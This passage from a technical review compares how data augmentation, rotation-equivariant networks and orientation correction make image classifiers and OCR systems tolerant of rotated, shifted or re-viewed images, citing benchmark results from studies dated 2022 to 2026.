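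Labels changed about 10% of the time when the shrunken photographs were about 220 pixels wide, close to the size most of the networks expect. At about 100 pixels, labels changed around 30% of the time for the more modern networks.

A second test used only ordinary crops and measured how typical each photograph was by comparing its ResNet-50 features with those of the ten most similar training images. A one-pixel shift almost never changed the predicted label for the most typical photographs, but it did nearly 30% of the time for the least typical. ImageNet photographs of the same class are often composed very similarly. Nearly all its pictures of Tibetan terriers, for example, are centred close-ups of the face, so a network can do well in training without learning to recognise a small terrier in the corner of a picture.

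Azulay and Weiss trained three networks on CIFAR-10, one without augmentation, one on images shrunk and moved around on a black background, and one on images enlarged and cropped. Augmentation made predictions more stable mainly within the range of sizes used in training, and neither augmented network showed signs of having learned a general tolerance for shifts. Engstrom and colleagues found something similar with rotation. Networks trained on images with black borders did worse on images with mirrored borders.

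Most convolutional networks are not fully invariant to shifts, even though they apply the same filters everywhere, because they subsample, keeping only some positions from one layer to the next. In InceptionResNetV2, one of the networks tested, the final layer keeps one position in every 60 in each direction, so exact invariance holds for only one shift in 3,600. A CIFAR-10 network without subsampling gave the same output for every shift, even with image sizes it had never trained on, and was about as accurate as a network with subsampling.

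### Measuring invariance on unfamiliar images

Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues provide the most favourable evidence on rotation (*In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant*, 2022). They trained ten ordinary convolutional networks on randomly rotated MNIST digits, and ten networks with built-in tolerance for rotations in steps of 45 degrees. They left out the 9s and hid the corners of every image behind a circular mask. All 20 networks scored above 98%.

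For each test image, they took the features just before the final layer at eight angles and calculated

deviation = (average distance of the eight sets of features from their mean) / (average distance between different images)

A deviation of zero means perfect invariance. If the eight sets lie 2 units from their mean on average and different images lie 10 units apart, the deviation is 0.2. Multiplying every feature by 5 changes the distances to 10 and 50 but leaves the deviation at 0.2. This is sensible because the final layer can undo the scaling without changing any prediction.

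Kvinge and colleagues repeated the measurement on noisy, blurred and inverted digits, on handwritten characters from another dataset, and on greyscale CIFAR-10 images. The augmented networks' features were much more invariant than those of untrained networks, and only slightly less invariant than those of the networks with built-in tolerance. Training on rotated digits had therefore produced some features that also tolerate rotation in other images, though Kvinge and colleagues describe the carry-over as mild.

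The ranking was different for the final predicted probabilities. Rotation changed them least in the untrained networks, more in the networks with built-in tolerance, and more still in the augmented ones. An untrained network gives almost the same output for every picture, so rotating the picture makes little difference. Apparent invariance on very unfamiliar images may therefore only mean that the network responds weakly to them.

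A lack of invariance can also carry over from pre-training. Kvinge and colleagues trained four types of network to classify ships seen from above, starting from either random weights or weights pre-trained on ImageNet. After 10,000 training steps, the pre-trained networks were slightly more accurate, but their features were less invariant, probably because most ImageNet objects are upright. There was no clear difference in the invariance of the predicted probabilities.

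Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues (2023), in *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying*, reached a much less favourable conclusion about augmentation. They trained small fully connected networks on digits, again without the 9s, using either quarter-turns or sideways shifts of a third of the image width that wrapped around at the edges. They compared plain augmentation with a network with built-in invariance and an augmented network whose loss also penalised different outputs for transformed copies.

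One measure, the logit error, is half the squared distance between the network's raw scores for an image and for its transformed copy. Another compares saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most influenced a prediction. The maps were first turned back to a common orientation, so a similarity of 1 means the network relied on the same parts of the digit each time.

| Transform | Network | Accuracy | Logit error | Saliency similarity |
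|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter-turns | built-in invariance | 94.6% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Quarter-turns | augmentation | 94.0% | 98.6 | 0.17 |
| Quarter-turns | augmentation and penalty | 87.9% | 0.02 | 0.95 |
| Shifts | built-in invariance | 96.6% | 0.0 | 1.00 |
| Shifts | augmentation | 96.2% | 50.8 | 0.57 |
| Shifts | augmentation and penalty | 93.1% | 0.01 | 0.95 |

The augmented networks were almost as accurate as those with built-in invariance, but their internal features often differed greatly between rotated copies of the same digit. These features still fell within the range that each network assigned to that digit. The networks had apparently learned to recognise each orientation of a digit more or less separately, which the loss does not penalise as long as the predicted labels are correct.

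The logit error of 98.6 exaggerates how much the predictions change. Scores of 5, 1 and 0 give exactly the same probabilities as scores of 15, 11 and 10, because only the differences between scores matter, yet the logit error between them is 150. Moskalev and colleagues therefore measured the change in predicted probabilities in their next test, where they gradually changed the test data from digits to FashionMNIST clothing. The consistency learned from augmentation deteriorated quickly, even with a slight change in the data. The networks with the penalty or built-in invariance stayed consistent.

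### What the penalty costs

The penalty made the networks consistent on unfamiliar images, but it lowered accuracy by 6.1 points with quarter-turns and 3.1 with shifts. A network can reduce the logit error without learning anything about rotation. For example, dividing all its logits by 10 divides the error by 100 without changing any predicted label. More generally, a network can become less sensitive to all changes, including those that distinguish one digit from another.

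Moskalev and colleagues examined this for a linear network with a weight matrix W, trained only to reduce the penalty. Each training step shrinks the network's response to the difference between an image and its transformed copy, x − gx. They prove that the network's greatest sensitivity in any direction cannot end higher than it started. The proof ignores the classification loss, which pushes sensitivity up. But in their experiments, networks trained with the penalty were considerably less sensitive to changes in the input than those trained with augmentation alone. This was also true when they divided the penalty by the size of the scores, so that shrinking the scores would not lower the penalty.

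On CIFAR-10, by contrast, Yang and colleagues found that a similar penalty raised worst-case accuracy considerably. The strength of the penalty may explain much of the difference. Yang and colleagues chose it for accuracy, whereas Moskalev and colleagues adjusted it until saliency similarity reached at least 0.95. A weaker penalty might have given them some of the same consistency with less loss of accuracy. Their strong penalty did not reliably protect accuracy as the images changed from digits towards clothing. Compared with plain augmentation, it helped networks trained on shifts keep more of their original accuracy, but not networks trained on quarter-turns.

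### Why the verdicts differ

The results conflict less than they seem to because the studies use different baselines. Kvinge and colleagues find that augmented networks are more invariant than untrained ones, and Moskalev and colleagues find that augmented networks are much less invariant than networks that are invariant by design.

Lyle and colleagues tracked the variation in a network's outputs during training, but did not divide it by how strongly the network responds to images in general. A network responds weakly to everything at first, so part of the growing variation on clothing images may reflect stronger responses overall. The feature measure used by Kvinge and colleagues removes this effect, but it ignores the final layer, where small differences between features can still change the prediction.

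The two unfavourable results on rotation also come from fully connected networks, while the favourable one comes from convolutional networks. Some of the favourable study's test images were noisy or blurred digits, which are much closer to the training set than clothing is. Kvinge and colleagues calculated each score from only 50 images, though they report that using more made little difference.

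The test by Azulay and Weiss is the easiest for someone using a classifier to interpret, because it counts how often the label changes, but it covers shifts rather than rotations. None of these studies trains a large network on rotated photographs and then counts label changes on rotated photographs of a different kind.

### Changes inside the network

*SEIS* (Lin, Farrahi and Cai, 2026) measures what augmentation changes in each layer. It compares a layer's responses to an image with its responses to a slightly transformed copy, and gives two scores between 0 and 1. The equivariance score is high if a linear rule can recover one set of responses from the other, which means the layer has kept the spatial information, possibly rearranged. The invariance score is high only if the responses also keep the same arrangement.

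A check of the method applied transforms directly to one layer's responses. With no transform, the equivariance and invariance scores were both close to 1. With rotation, scaling or shifts, the equivariance score stayed above 0.85 and the invariance score dropped sharply. With random responses, both were close to zero.

They then trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with and without mild augmentation (rotations of up to 15 degrees, small shifts and small changes of size). In the deepest layers, augmentation raised the invariance score from 0.28 to 0.41 and the equivariance score from 0.45 to 0.62. The network had therefore become more tolerant without discarding spatial information. Larger ResNets showed the same pattern. In a network that outlines objects, augmentation raised the invariance score at the narrowest layer from 0.09 to 0.18. It also raised the equivariance score from 0.44 to 0.63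 in an early layer of the part that rebuilds the full-size outline.

Kvinge and colleagues found no such gain in equivariance during training on rotated digits, but their test was stricter because it required each feature map (the grid of responses from one filter) to rotate with the image. The equivariance score in *SEIS* also counts information that a linear rule can recover after the layer has rearranged it. Hölzl and colleagues, who also used a linear rule, found a small gain from augmentation.

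Lin and colleagues tested these networks on the same kinds of image and transform used in training, so the gains do not show that the tolerance would carry over to other kinds. Even under these conditions, an invariance score of 0.41 is far from 1. Without augmentation, invariance seems to depend on the type of network. Among models pre-trained on ImageNet, a vision transformer scored 0.03 to 0.06 across its layers, while EfficientNet-B0, a convolutional network, reached 0.28 in its last layers.

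### From common classes to rare ones

Tolerance to rotation may also fail to carry over from one class to another within a single training set. If a dataset shows thousands of cars at every angle but only five tractors, a network could in principle learn about rotation from the cars and apply it to the tractors. Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?* with Kuzushiji-49, a set of handwritten Japanese characters in 49 classes.

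The researchers removed examples until 7,864 remained, with 4,828 in the largest class and 5 in the smallest. They then rotated each remaining image once, by a random angle, and left it at that angle throughout training, whereas augmentation would keep changing the angle. They made 30 such training sets, varying which classes were common, and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed when they rotated new images from each class.

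The networks were much less tolerant of rotation in rare classes than in common ones. Showing the rare classes more often late in training helped a little, but repeating the same five images adds no new angles. A simpler convolutional network had the same problem.

The rare classes also had fewer different characters to learn from, which might have explained the result. Zhou and colleagues therefore built sets in which every class had five original images and the larger classes had more transformed copies of them. Tolerance still rose with class size, so the variety of transforms within a class mattered more than the number of original images.

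Their remedy is a second network that learns, without class labels, how images in the dataset vary, and then produces altered copies of images from the rare classes. They knew of no such network that could learn rotation, so they tried it on changes in background brightness and stroke thickness. Accuracy, averaged equally over the classes, rose from 42.2% to 50.0% for background brightness and from 39.5% to 49.2% for stroke thickness. On German traffic signs with a similar imbalance, it rose from 64.5% to 75.2%. On iNaturalist, a collection of more than 8,000 species, the method brought no improvement.

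Rotation needs no such network, because software can rotate the rare images directly. In the stroke-thickness test, applying the true transform to images of every class gave 53.6%, better than the learned version. It is therefore better to augment every class than to assume that rotated examples of common objects will make a classifier tolerant of rotation in rare ones.

### Turning an object in depth

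Flat transforms can imitate a tilted camera, but not a camera that moves around the object. Suppose that the camera is far away, so that a point at position (X, Y) and depth Z on the object appears at (X, Y) in the picture. Turning the object by an angle θ about a vertical axis moves the point to

u′ = X cos θ + Z sin θ

v′ = Y

After a 30-degree turn, a point in the middle of the picture stays there if its depth is 0, but moves 50 pixels sideways if its depth is 100. An ordinary photograph doesn't record depth, so no rule based on pixel positions alone can produce the new view. The turn may also reveal surfaces that the first photograph doesn't show.

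*Omniview-Tuning* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2024) measured how changes of viewpoint affect CLIP, a type of model that is trained to match pictures with captions and can classify a picture by choosing the best-fitting label. OpenCLIP, an openly available version, was trained on two billion captioned pictures. Its ViT-L/14 model scored 75.2% on ImageNet but only 53.2% on ImageNet-V+, a set of computer-generated pictures of objects from unusual viewpoints. The two sets also differ in style, so viewpoint may not account for the whole gap.

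To provide more viewpoints for training, Ruan and colleagues collected 4.6 million images of about 95,000 objects. Some were frames from videos of real objects, and others were renders of about 24,500 3D models, each shown from 100 random directions, all from above. They used a vision-language model to write the captions. It sometimes mislabelled a couch as a bed or chair when the view changed, so they gave it the correct category in advance.

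Training on these images teaches the model to match each picture to its caption and to give similar internal features to different views of the same object. For the second aim, the method finds the centre of an object's views in feature space and pulls the five farthest views towards it. Like worst-of-k training, this concentrates on the hardest cases. To preserve what the model has already learned, the method keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small number of additional ones.

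The table compares two OpenCLIP models before and after this training.

| Test images | ViT-B/32 (smaller) | ViT-L/14 (larger) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 66.5% → 67.8% | 75.2% → 77.3% |
| ImageNet-V+ (unusual viewpoints, computer-generated) | 37.1% → 59.5% | 53.2% → 69.8% |
| OOD-CV (unusual poses, real photographs) | 46.9% → 52.8% | 52.4% → 57.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.8% → 65.0% | 83.7% → 79.2% |
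| ImageNet-R (ImageNet objects in other styles) | 61.0% → 50.3% | 74.5% → 71.3% |

The gains were largest on computer-generated pictures, which resemble part of the new training data. ImageNet-V+ comes from the same earlier project as one of the three sources of training images. On real photographs of unusual poses, the gains were only 5 to 6 points. MetaCLIP, a stronger model of the larger size, gained 9.0 points on ImageNet-V+ but lost 1.9 on the real photographs. Tolerance for new viewpoints therefore also seems to depend on how closely the test images resemble the training images. Both OpenCLIP models improved on ImageNet itself but lost accuracy on CIFAR-100 and on pictures in other styles, and the smaller model lost much more.

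Ruan and colleagues found that rewarding agreement between views helped more than adding new views alone. When they trained the larger OpenCLIP model only to match pictures from new viewpoints with captions, its average over four viewpoint tests rose from 53.4% to 56.0%. An extra module for extracting stable features raised it to 57.5%, and pulling the outlying views together raised it to 62.3%. That last step also restored nearly all the accuracy lost on ordinary images.

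They also used a CLIP model trained this way as the image-reading part of LLaVA, a model that describes pictures and answers questions about them. With the larger LLaVA model, the share of descriptions naming the correct object rose from 21.2% to 26.4% on ImageNet-V+. On real photographs of unusual poses, it hardly changed, going from 48.6% to 48.2%.

Later work also distinguishes familiar viewpoints from new ones. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) gives pre-trained models example views of objects from certain angles and tests how well their features mark out objects seen from others. In *Every9D-22M* (2026), which studies orientation recognition in three dimensions, models trained on a single dataset did well on that dataset and worse on others. The drop was largest for models trained on ImageNet3D, whose photographs mostly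 show objects from the side and not from above or below. Models trained on a broader range of viewpoints did considerably worse on ImageNet3D, because its test images favour models biased towards the usual camera positions.

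## How augmentation compares with built-in invariance and with correcting the image first

With augmentation, a network learns from examples how to treat rotated images. One main alternative is to build the symmetry into the network, so that its output stays the same under certain rotations whatever weights it learns. The other is to turn each image to a standard orientation before the network classifies it. In most published comparisons, both beat augmentation on rotated images, most clearly in worst-case accuracy. But built-in symmetry needs a special architecture and is exact for only a few rotations, and correction fails when the estimated angle is wrong.

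### Sharing rotated copies of a filter

A convolutional network scans an image with filters, which are small grids of weights. At each position, it multiplies each pixel under the filter by the matching weight and adds up the results. For example, a 2-by-2 filter with weights of 1 in the top row and −1 in the bottom row responds to light above dark. A network with built-in quarter-turn symmetry also applies the same filter turned anticlockwise by 90, 180 and 270 degrees.

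If the top two pixels are 1 and the bottom two are 0, the four copies give

2, 0, −2, 0

Turning the picture anticlockwise by 90 degrees puts the bright pixels on the left, and the copies give

0, 2, 0, −2

The same numbers have moved one place along, so the layer is equivariant. If the network then sets negative numbers to zero, as many do, the four responses add up to 2 in both cases, which makes their sum invariant. The four copies share one set of four weights, so the network learns a quarter as many weights as it would with four separate filters.

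Later layers have to preserve this pattern. Write z₀ to z₃ for the four blocks of features, one for each orientation. The first two output blocks are

y₀ = W₀z₀ + W₁z₁ + W₂z₂ + W₃z₃

y₁ = W₃z₀ + W₀z₁ + W₁z₂ + W₂z₃

and the other two continue the pattern. Each weight matrix depends only on how far apart two orientations are, so moving the inputs one place along does the same to the outputs. An unrestricted layer would need 16 matrices instead of four.

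*Vanilla Group Equivariant Vision Transformer* (Fu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses this scheme in transformers. A transformer also attaches a code to each image patch to mark its position, which changes when the image is turned, so the paper gives the same code to all the positions that a patch can reach by quarter-turns. VMamba needs a different change because it reads the patches as a sequence along four paths. *Rotation Equivariant Mamba for Vision Tasks* makes the four paths rotated copies of one another, so turning the image swaps the paths without changing the order of patches along them.

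Building in more rotation angles takes more computation. In *REViT*, Zaheer, Holston and Park (2026) built transformers with about 44,000 parameters each. The version without rotational symmetry needed 29 million multiplications and additions, compared with 116 million for four rotations and 233 million for eight. Memory use rose in the same proportions. In a separate test on rotated digits, accuracy rose only from 98.7% with four rotations to 99.0% with twelve, then fell to 98.9% with sixteen.

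The symmetry is also exact only for quarter-turns, because turning a filter by 45 degrees requires interpolation. On rotated digits, the mismatch between an image's features and those of its rotated copy was about a thousand times larger when the model used eight rotations instead of four, though still far smaller than in an ordinary transformer.

### Four strengths of augmentation on ImageNet-100

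*Rotation Equivariant Mamba for Vision Tasks* has the most direct comparison with augmentation. An ordinary VMamba and an equivariant one were each trained from random weights with four ranges of random rotation on ImageNet-100, a hundred-class version of ImageNet with 130,000 training and 5,000 test photographs. The table shows accuracy at the four quarter-turns.

| Network | Training rotations | 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° |
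|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 87.96% | 76.44% | 74.86% | 76.84% |
| Ordinary | up to 30° | 87.80% | 77.82% | 75.72% | 76.96% |
| Ordinary | up to 120° | 86.52% | 84.20% | 79.12% | 83.28% |
| Ordinary | up to 180° | 86.50% | 85.34% | 85.18% | 85.00% |
| Equivariant | none | 88.54% | 88.54% | 88.54% | 88.54% |
| Equivariant | up to 30° | 88.58% | 88.58% | 88.58% | 88.58% |
| Equivariant | up to 120° | 88.44% | 88.44% | 88.44% | 88.44% |
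| Equivariant | up to 180° | 88.48% | 88.48% | 88.48% | 88.48% |

Augmentation helped mainly within the range of angles it covered. Rotations of up to 120 degrees raised accuracy on sideways pictures by 6 to 8 points but on upside-down ones by only 4. With rotations through the full circle, accuracy ranged from 85.00% to 86.50%, and averaged 85.2% over the three turned positions, compared with 76.0% without augmentation. That closed about three quarters of the gap to the equivariant network but lowered accuracy on upright pictures by 1.5 points. Augmentation would raise overall accuracy if more than about 14% of pictures were turned by a quarter-turn or more.

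The equivariant network makes the same prediction at all four angles, so its average-case and worst-case accuracy over quarter-turns both equal its clean accuracy. The augmented network's worst-case accuracy is at most 85.00%, its accuracy at the worst single angle, and is probably lower.

The equivariant network's lead on upright pictures is less certain. The lead without augmentation was 0.6 points, and with 5,000 test photographs, the choice of photographs alone gives each score a standard error of about half a point. Still, there is no sign that built-in symmetry reduced clean accuracy, and the network has 10 million parameters instead of 30 million. It uses about the same number of arithmetic operations but runs about 1.2 times slower.

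The guarantee does not apply between quarter-turns, but the equivariant network still did better than the ordinary one when tested on rotations in 15-degree steps. An earlier rotation-invariant version of VMamba was stable at the quarter-turns, but its accuracy dropped sharply between them.

Built-in symmetry also did better than running an ordinary network on all four quarter-turns of the image and averaging the results. The ordinary network had to be half as wide to keep the total computation the same, and it scored 84.5%, compared with 88.6% for the network with built-in symmetry.

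The benefit of built-in equivariance depends on the kind of image. In segmentation, the larger equivariant VMamba scored 3 to 6 points higher than the ordinary one on aerial and medical images, but 1.8 points lower on ADE20K, a set of everyday scenes. Rotation changed the typical position of each class (sky at the top, road at the bottom) much more in the everyday scenes than in the aerial and medical images.

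### The choice of baseline

Each of the three papers on equivariant networks proposes the architecture that performs best in its comparison, and two of the papers share several authors. Researchers who propose an architecture have more reason to tune it than the augmented baseline.

Zaheer and colleagues compared their network with augmentation on Rotated MNIST, a set of 62,000 small images of rotated handwritten digits. An ordinary vision transformer scored 81.25% without augmentation and 91.67% with random shifts and rotations in steps of 45 degrees. Their own network, with eight built-in rotations, scored 98.03%. A version of it without rotational symmetry scored 95.97%, so other features of the design account for about two thirds of its 6.4-point lead over the augmented transformer.

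They also report 79.27% accuracy on upright ImageNet photographs, compared with 72.08% for a small vision transformer trained with rotations and flips. The table has no score for that transformer trained without rotations. Fu and colleagues got 78.23% from an ordinary transformer of the same size trained with a different recipe, which would reduce the lead to about 1 point.

In Fu and colleagues' own tests on ImageNet, built-in symmetry raised clean accuracy by between 0.1 and 3.1 points. The largest gain, from 77.18% to 80.28%, was probably over a weak baseline, because the ordinary network used for comparison did worse than a smaller one of the same type. The evidence that built-in symmetry need not reduce clean accuracy is therefore stronger than the evidence that it adds several points. Hölzl and colleagues, who also designed their own equivariant network, found that its lead disappeared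 after pre-training.

### Turning every image to a standard orientation

Correction lets an ordinary network do the classifying. The simplest version needs no training. In *Training or Architecture?*, Gandikota and colleagues introduced orbit mapping, which picks one member of an image's orbit by a fixed rule:

1. Blur the image slightly to reduce noise.
2. At points along two circles around the centre, find the direction in which brightness rises fastest, and how steeply.
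3. Average these arrows.
4. Turn the image until the average arrow points straight up, then classify it.

Suppose the average arrow leans 40 degrees to the right. The method turns the image 40 degrees to the left. If someone first turns the photograph another 30 degrees to the right, the average arrow leans 70 degrees, the method turns the image back by 70, and the classifier receives the same picture as before.

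Orbit mapping turns rotated copies of one photograph to the same angle, but that angle isn't necessarily upright, and it may differ between two photographs of similar cars. The network therefore still has to recognise cars at many angles, which probably explains why orbit mapping also lowers clean accuracy.

Gandikota, Geiping and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Strategy to Provable Invariance via Orbit Mapping*, compared augmentation with more alternatives, including an equivariant transformer network (ETN), which learns to undo the rotation, and pooling, which runs the network on all four quarter-turns of an image and combines the features. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, with test images rotated through the full circle in one-degree steps.

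| Method | Extra computation | Clean | Average case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | none | 94.0% | 40.1% | 1.3% |
| Random rotation | very little | 85.5% | 76.0% | 44.7% |
| Mixed random rotation | very little | 92.4% | 82.2% | 48.1% |
| Worst-of-10 training | about 5 times the training | 69.3% | 68.5% | 50.2% |
| Learned correction (ETN) | an added network | 84.4% | 80.3% | 64.1% |
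| Orbit mapping | very little | 88.0% | 84.1% | 68.6% |
| Orbit mapping + random rotation | very little | 85.4% | 81.8% | 71.1% |
| Pooling | 4 times | 93.6% | 66.5% | 20.2% |
| Pooling + random rotation | 4 times | 91.4% | 84.7% | 67.3% |
| Pooling + orbit mapping | 4 times | 91.9% | 88.8% | 76.3% |
| Pooling + orbit mapping + mixed rotation | 4 times | 91.1% | 90.1% | 82.7% |

Orbit mapping beat plain random rotation on all three measures, and its worst-case accuracy was 24 points higher. On the bird photographs, its worst-case accuracy was 58.8%, compared with 41.0% for random rotation. It also helped with skin lesions, where augmentation had made no difference, raising worst-case accuracy from 82.5% to 88.0%.

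Plain random rotation, the usual augmentation baseline, was weaker than mixed rotation, which turns only some of the training images and varies the interpolation method. Mixed rotation scored 6.9 points higher on upright images and 6.2 points higher in the average case. Orbit mapping beat mixed rotation by only 2 points in the average case and trailed it by 4 points on upright images, but still led by about 20 points in the worst case.

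In theory, orbit mapping makes the average-case and worst-case scores equal, but this doesn't hold for images made of pixels. If the arrows around the circles nearly cancel out, a little blur from interpolation can change their average direction, and the method then turns the image to a different angle. Rotating the test images with nearest-neighbour interpolation, which copies the closest pixel instead of blending several, reduced orbit mapping's worst-case accuracy from 68.6% to 34.6%. Gandikota and colleagues expect a smaller effect when the object itself is rotated before being photographed, because the camera converts the scene to pixels only once.

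Results for 3D shapes support this explanation, because points in space can rotate without interpolation. Gandikota and colleagues aligned each shape's main axes with the coordinate axes before classifying it with PointNet, a network for sets of points. Accuracy was 75.4% at every angle tested. Training with random rotations instead gave 63.9% on untouched shapes and 45.5% in the worst case. Ordinary training gave 85.3% on untouched shapes, so this correction also lowered accuracy on them, by 9.9 percentage points.

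### Scanned pages and detector errors

Documents are good candidates for correction because text has a clear right way up. In *Seeing Straight*, Goswami, Ravi and colleagues (2025) trained a detector to recognise a page's rotation, so that software could turn the page back before reading the text. The detector examines the whole page and up to 16 crops of it, then averages the features before choosing an angle. It has about 304 million parameters and takes half a second per page on a fast processor.

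With four possible quarter-turns, the detector was right on 96.8% of English pages and 92.7% of pages in 11 Indian languages. With twelve possible angles, 30 degrees apart, the scores were 98.0% and 96.7%. The two English scores are not directly comparable, because the higher score on the harder twelve-angle task comes from a separate set of only 50 forms.

The next table shows how accurately several programs extracted the company, date, address and total from receipts. The rotated set was split evenly among turns of 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, so a quarter of its receipts were still upright.

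| Program | Upright | Turned | Turned, then corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesseract | 49.1% | 24.1% | 49.0% |
| docTR | 64.5% | 15.6% | 63.1% |
| LLaMA-4 Maverick | 70.3% | 47.8% | 70.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 72.6% | 68.2% | 72.3% |
| Gemini-2.5 Pro | 62.8% | 46.6% | 60.7% |
| Gemini-2.5 Flash | 70.1% | 69.7% | 70.1% |

Correcting the rotation first restored nearly all the accuracy that Tesseract and docTR, two conventional OCR systems, had lost. docTR's score on the rotated set of receipts is about a quarter of its upright score, as one would expect if it could read only the receipts in that set that were still upright.

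The other four are large vision-language models, which take both images and text as input, and the correction had mixed effects on them. Gemini-2.5 Flash hardly needed it. The model could read rotated receipts even though, when asked, it named the correct quarter-turn for only 40% of English pages, so its tolerance didn't depend on being able to state the angle. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

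Correction was less successful for the Gemini models on Indian-language pages turned to any of twelve angles. Turning the pages raised Gemini-2.5 Flash's word error score (lower is better) from 35.0 to 66.4, and correction lowered it only to 53.7. Detector errors can't explain most of the remaining gap, because the detector was right on 96.7% of these pages. On the same pages, correction lowered LLaMA-4's score from 93.0 to 47.0, close to its upright score of 46.7. It is unclear why the Gemini models recovered less.

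A detector error can cause a page that was already upright to be rotated. Goswami and colleagues found that wide margins and off-centre text caused many of the errors. The detector also sometimes classified a 90-degree rotation as 270 degrees, which leaves the page upside down after correction.

A short calculation shows when correction is worthwhile. Let U be a reader's accuracy on upright pages, T its lower accuracy on turned ones, s the share of pages that arrive turned, and e the detector's error rate. If errors are equally common on upright and turned pages, accuracy is

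without correction: (1 − s)U + sT

with correction: (1 − e)U + eT

Correction therefore helps only if the detector's error rate is lower than the share of pages that arrive turned. In the receipt test, that share was 75%, so almost any detector would have helped. In an office where 5% of pages arrive turned, a detector that is wrong on 7.3% of pages, as this one was on Indian-language pages, would do more harm than good. The error rate can also be much higher on unfamiliar material. A version trained only on English documents was wrong on 22.6% of the Indian-language pages.

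### Text that runs in several directions

Some photographs have no single correct orientation. In *ROSA*, Maina, Ivetta and colleagues (2025) studied pictures that blind and partially sighted people took to ask questions about everyday objects. In one picture, the word "spice" on a packet is upside down and the name of the spice runs vertically. Nearly 20% of the pictures in their sample of text questions contained wrongly oriented text.

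Maina and colleagues also interviewed eight people with visual impairments, who judged by touch whether the text on objects such as boxes was the right way up. Many objects feel the same in more than one orientation, so the person holding the camera often can't tell which way up the text is. For their tests, the researchers turned other photographs to match these interviews.

Rotated sampling gives a model several rotated copies of a photograph, each with the same question. The model produces several answers for each copy, with a confidence score for each answer, and the method combines them. Unlike correcting the image first, this doesn't require deciding which way is up, and each piece of text may be readable in at least one copy.

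Wrongly oriented text lowered accuracy by about 7.7 points on average when the models used greedy decoding, the usual method of choosing the most probable word at each step. The best model scored 11.7 points higher with rotated sampling than with greedy decoding. This comparison doesn't separate the benefit of rotation from that of drawing several answers, which can improve results by itself. Rotated sampling multiplies the computation for every question, but it works with an existing model and needs no training.

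### Combining methods, and when to augment

Methods combine well when they fail at different angles. Pooling is exact for quarter-turns but weak at the angles in between. Orbit mapping covers every angle but sometimes picks an unstable one. On CIFAR-10, the worst-case score was 20.2% with pooling alone, 68.6% with orbit mapping alone, and 76.3% with both.

Augmentation can also make networks with built-in symmetry more robust to rotation. Gandikota and colleagues tested an equivariant network with four built-in rotations on Rotated MNIST. Its worst-case accuracy across all whole-degree rotations rose from 96.8% to 98.4% with random rotation in training, and to 98.6% when orbit mapping was added. On ImageNet-100, augmentation with rotations through the full circle lowered the equivariant VMamba's accuracy on upright images by only 0.06 points, compared with 1.5 for the ordinary VMamba.

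Adding augmentation to a good correction method is less clearly worthwhile. Plain random rotation raised orbit mapping's worst-case accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 2.5 points but lowered its clean and average-case accuracy by more than 2 points each. Based on the ImageNet-100 figures, if an ordinary VMamba classified photographs after a detector had turned them upright, full-circle augmentation would raise overall accuracy only when the detector left more than about 14% of them at a wrong quarter-turn. Mixed rotation worked better with orbit mapping, raising worst-case accuracy to 75.3% and average-case accuracy slightly, to 85.3%, while lowering clean accuracy by 1.3 points.

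Adding orbit mapping only at test time to a CIFAR-10 network trained with random rotation raised worst-case accuracy from 44.7% to 52.2%, but lowered clean accuracy from 85.5% to 79.3%. The correction interpolates an image that the test has already interpolated, and the network had not trained on images interpolated twice. It is therefore better to apply the correction during training as well.

The methods also differ in what they require of a developer. To build in symmetry, the developer must choose the exact set of rotations before training and usually has to train a new network. Correction requires a rule or detector that works on the images being corrected. Augmentation requires only a range of transforms that leave the labels correct, and it adds no computation at prediction time.

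Augmentation is the sensible choice for adapting an existing model, for small tilts, and for skew or perspective, which rotational symmetry doesn't cover. It also makes sense when an image has no reliable sign of which way is up and occasional inconsistent answers are acceptable. Built-in symmetry is safer for images such as tissue samples, where a quarter-turn should never change the answer. For scanned text, detecting and correcting the orientation first is usually better, provided the detector is wrong less often than pages are scanned in the wrong orientation.

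## Whether large pre-training runs rotate their images

Most developers start from a model that someone else pre-trained on millions or billions of images, so the model's tolerance for tilted pictures depends partly on how the pre-training run altered those images. The best-documented general-purpose runs crop their images, and some also flip them or change their colours, but their documentation doesn't list rotation. The known exceptions mostly use images whose rotation should not affect the output, such as scanned pages and galaxies.

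*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) lists a random square crop as the only augmentation used to train CLIP, which matches pictures with captions. *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems* (Mason, Gjølbye and colleagues, 2025) summarises the augmentations used for four other models. Google's supervised vision transformer (ViT) trained on cropped and flipped images, and OpenCLIP mostly on cropped ones. DINOv2 and DINOv3, which learn from images without labels, added colour changes, blur and solarisation (inverting the brightest pixels). *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) describes the crops in detail and leaves other settings to an appendix and the released code.

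Three specialised runs and one small general-purpose run rotate their images. Among the specialised runs, *LightOnOCR* (Taghadouini, Cavaillès and Aubertin, 2026) trained a model to transcribe document pages. *Self-Supervised Representation Learning for JWST Galaxy Images and Low Resolution Spectra* (Cheng, Fouesneau and colleagues, 2026) used pictures from the James Webb Space Telescope (JWST), and *Polis* (Rusnak, Kovalenko and colleagues, 2026) used three-dimensional scans of cities. The general-purpose run is from *Simplifying CLIP* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which trained SiCLIP, a reduced version of CLIP, on a single graphics card with RandAugment.

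In the last column of the table, "absent" means that the developers give a complete list of augmentations and rotation is not on it. "Not listed" means that the description gives examples and may be incomplete.

| Model | Year | Training data | Geometric transforms | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised ViT | 2020 | 14 million images | crops, flips | not listed |
| CLIP | 2021 | 400 million captioned images | crops | absent |
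| OpenCLIP | 2022 | 2 billion captioned images | crops | not listed |
| DINOv2 | 2023 | 142 million images | crops, flips | not listed |
| SiCLIP | 2024 | 12 million captioned images | crops, RandAugment | stated, through RandAugment |
| DINOv3 | 2025 | 1.7 billion images | crops, flips | not listed |
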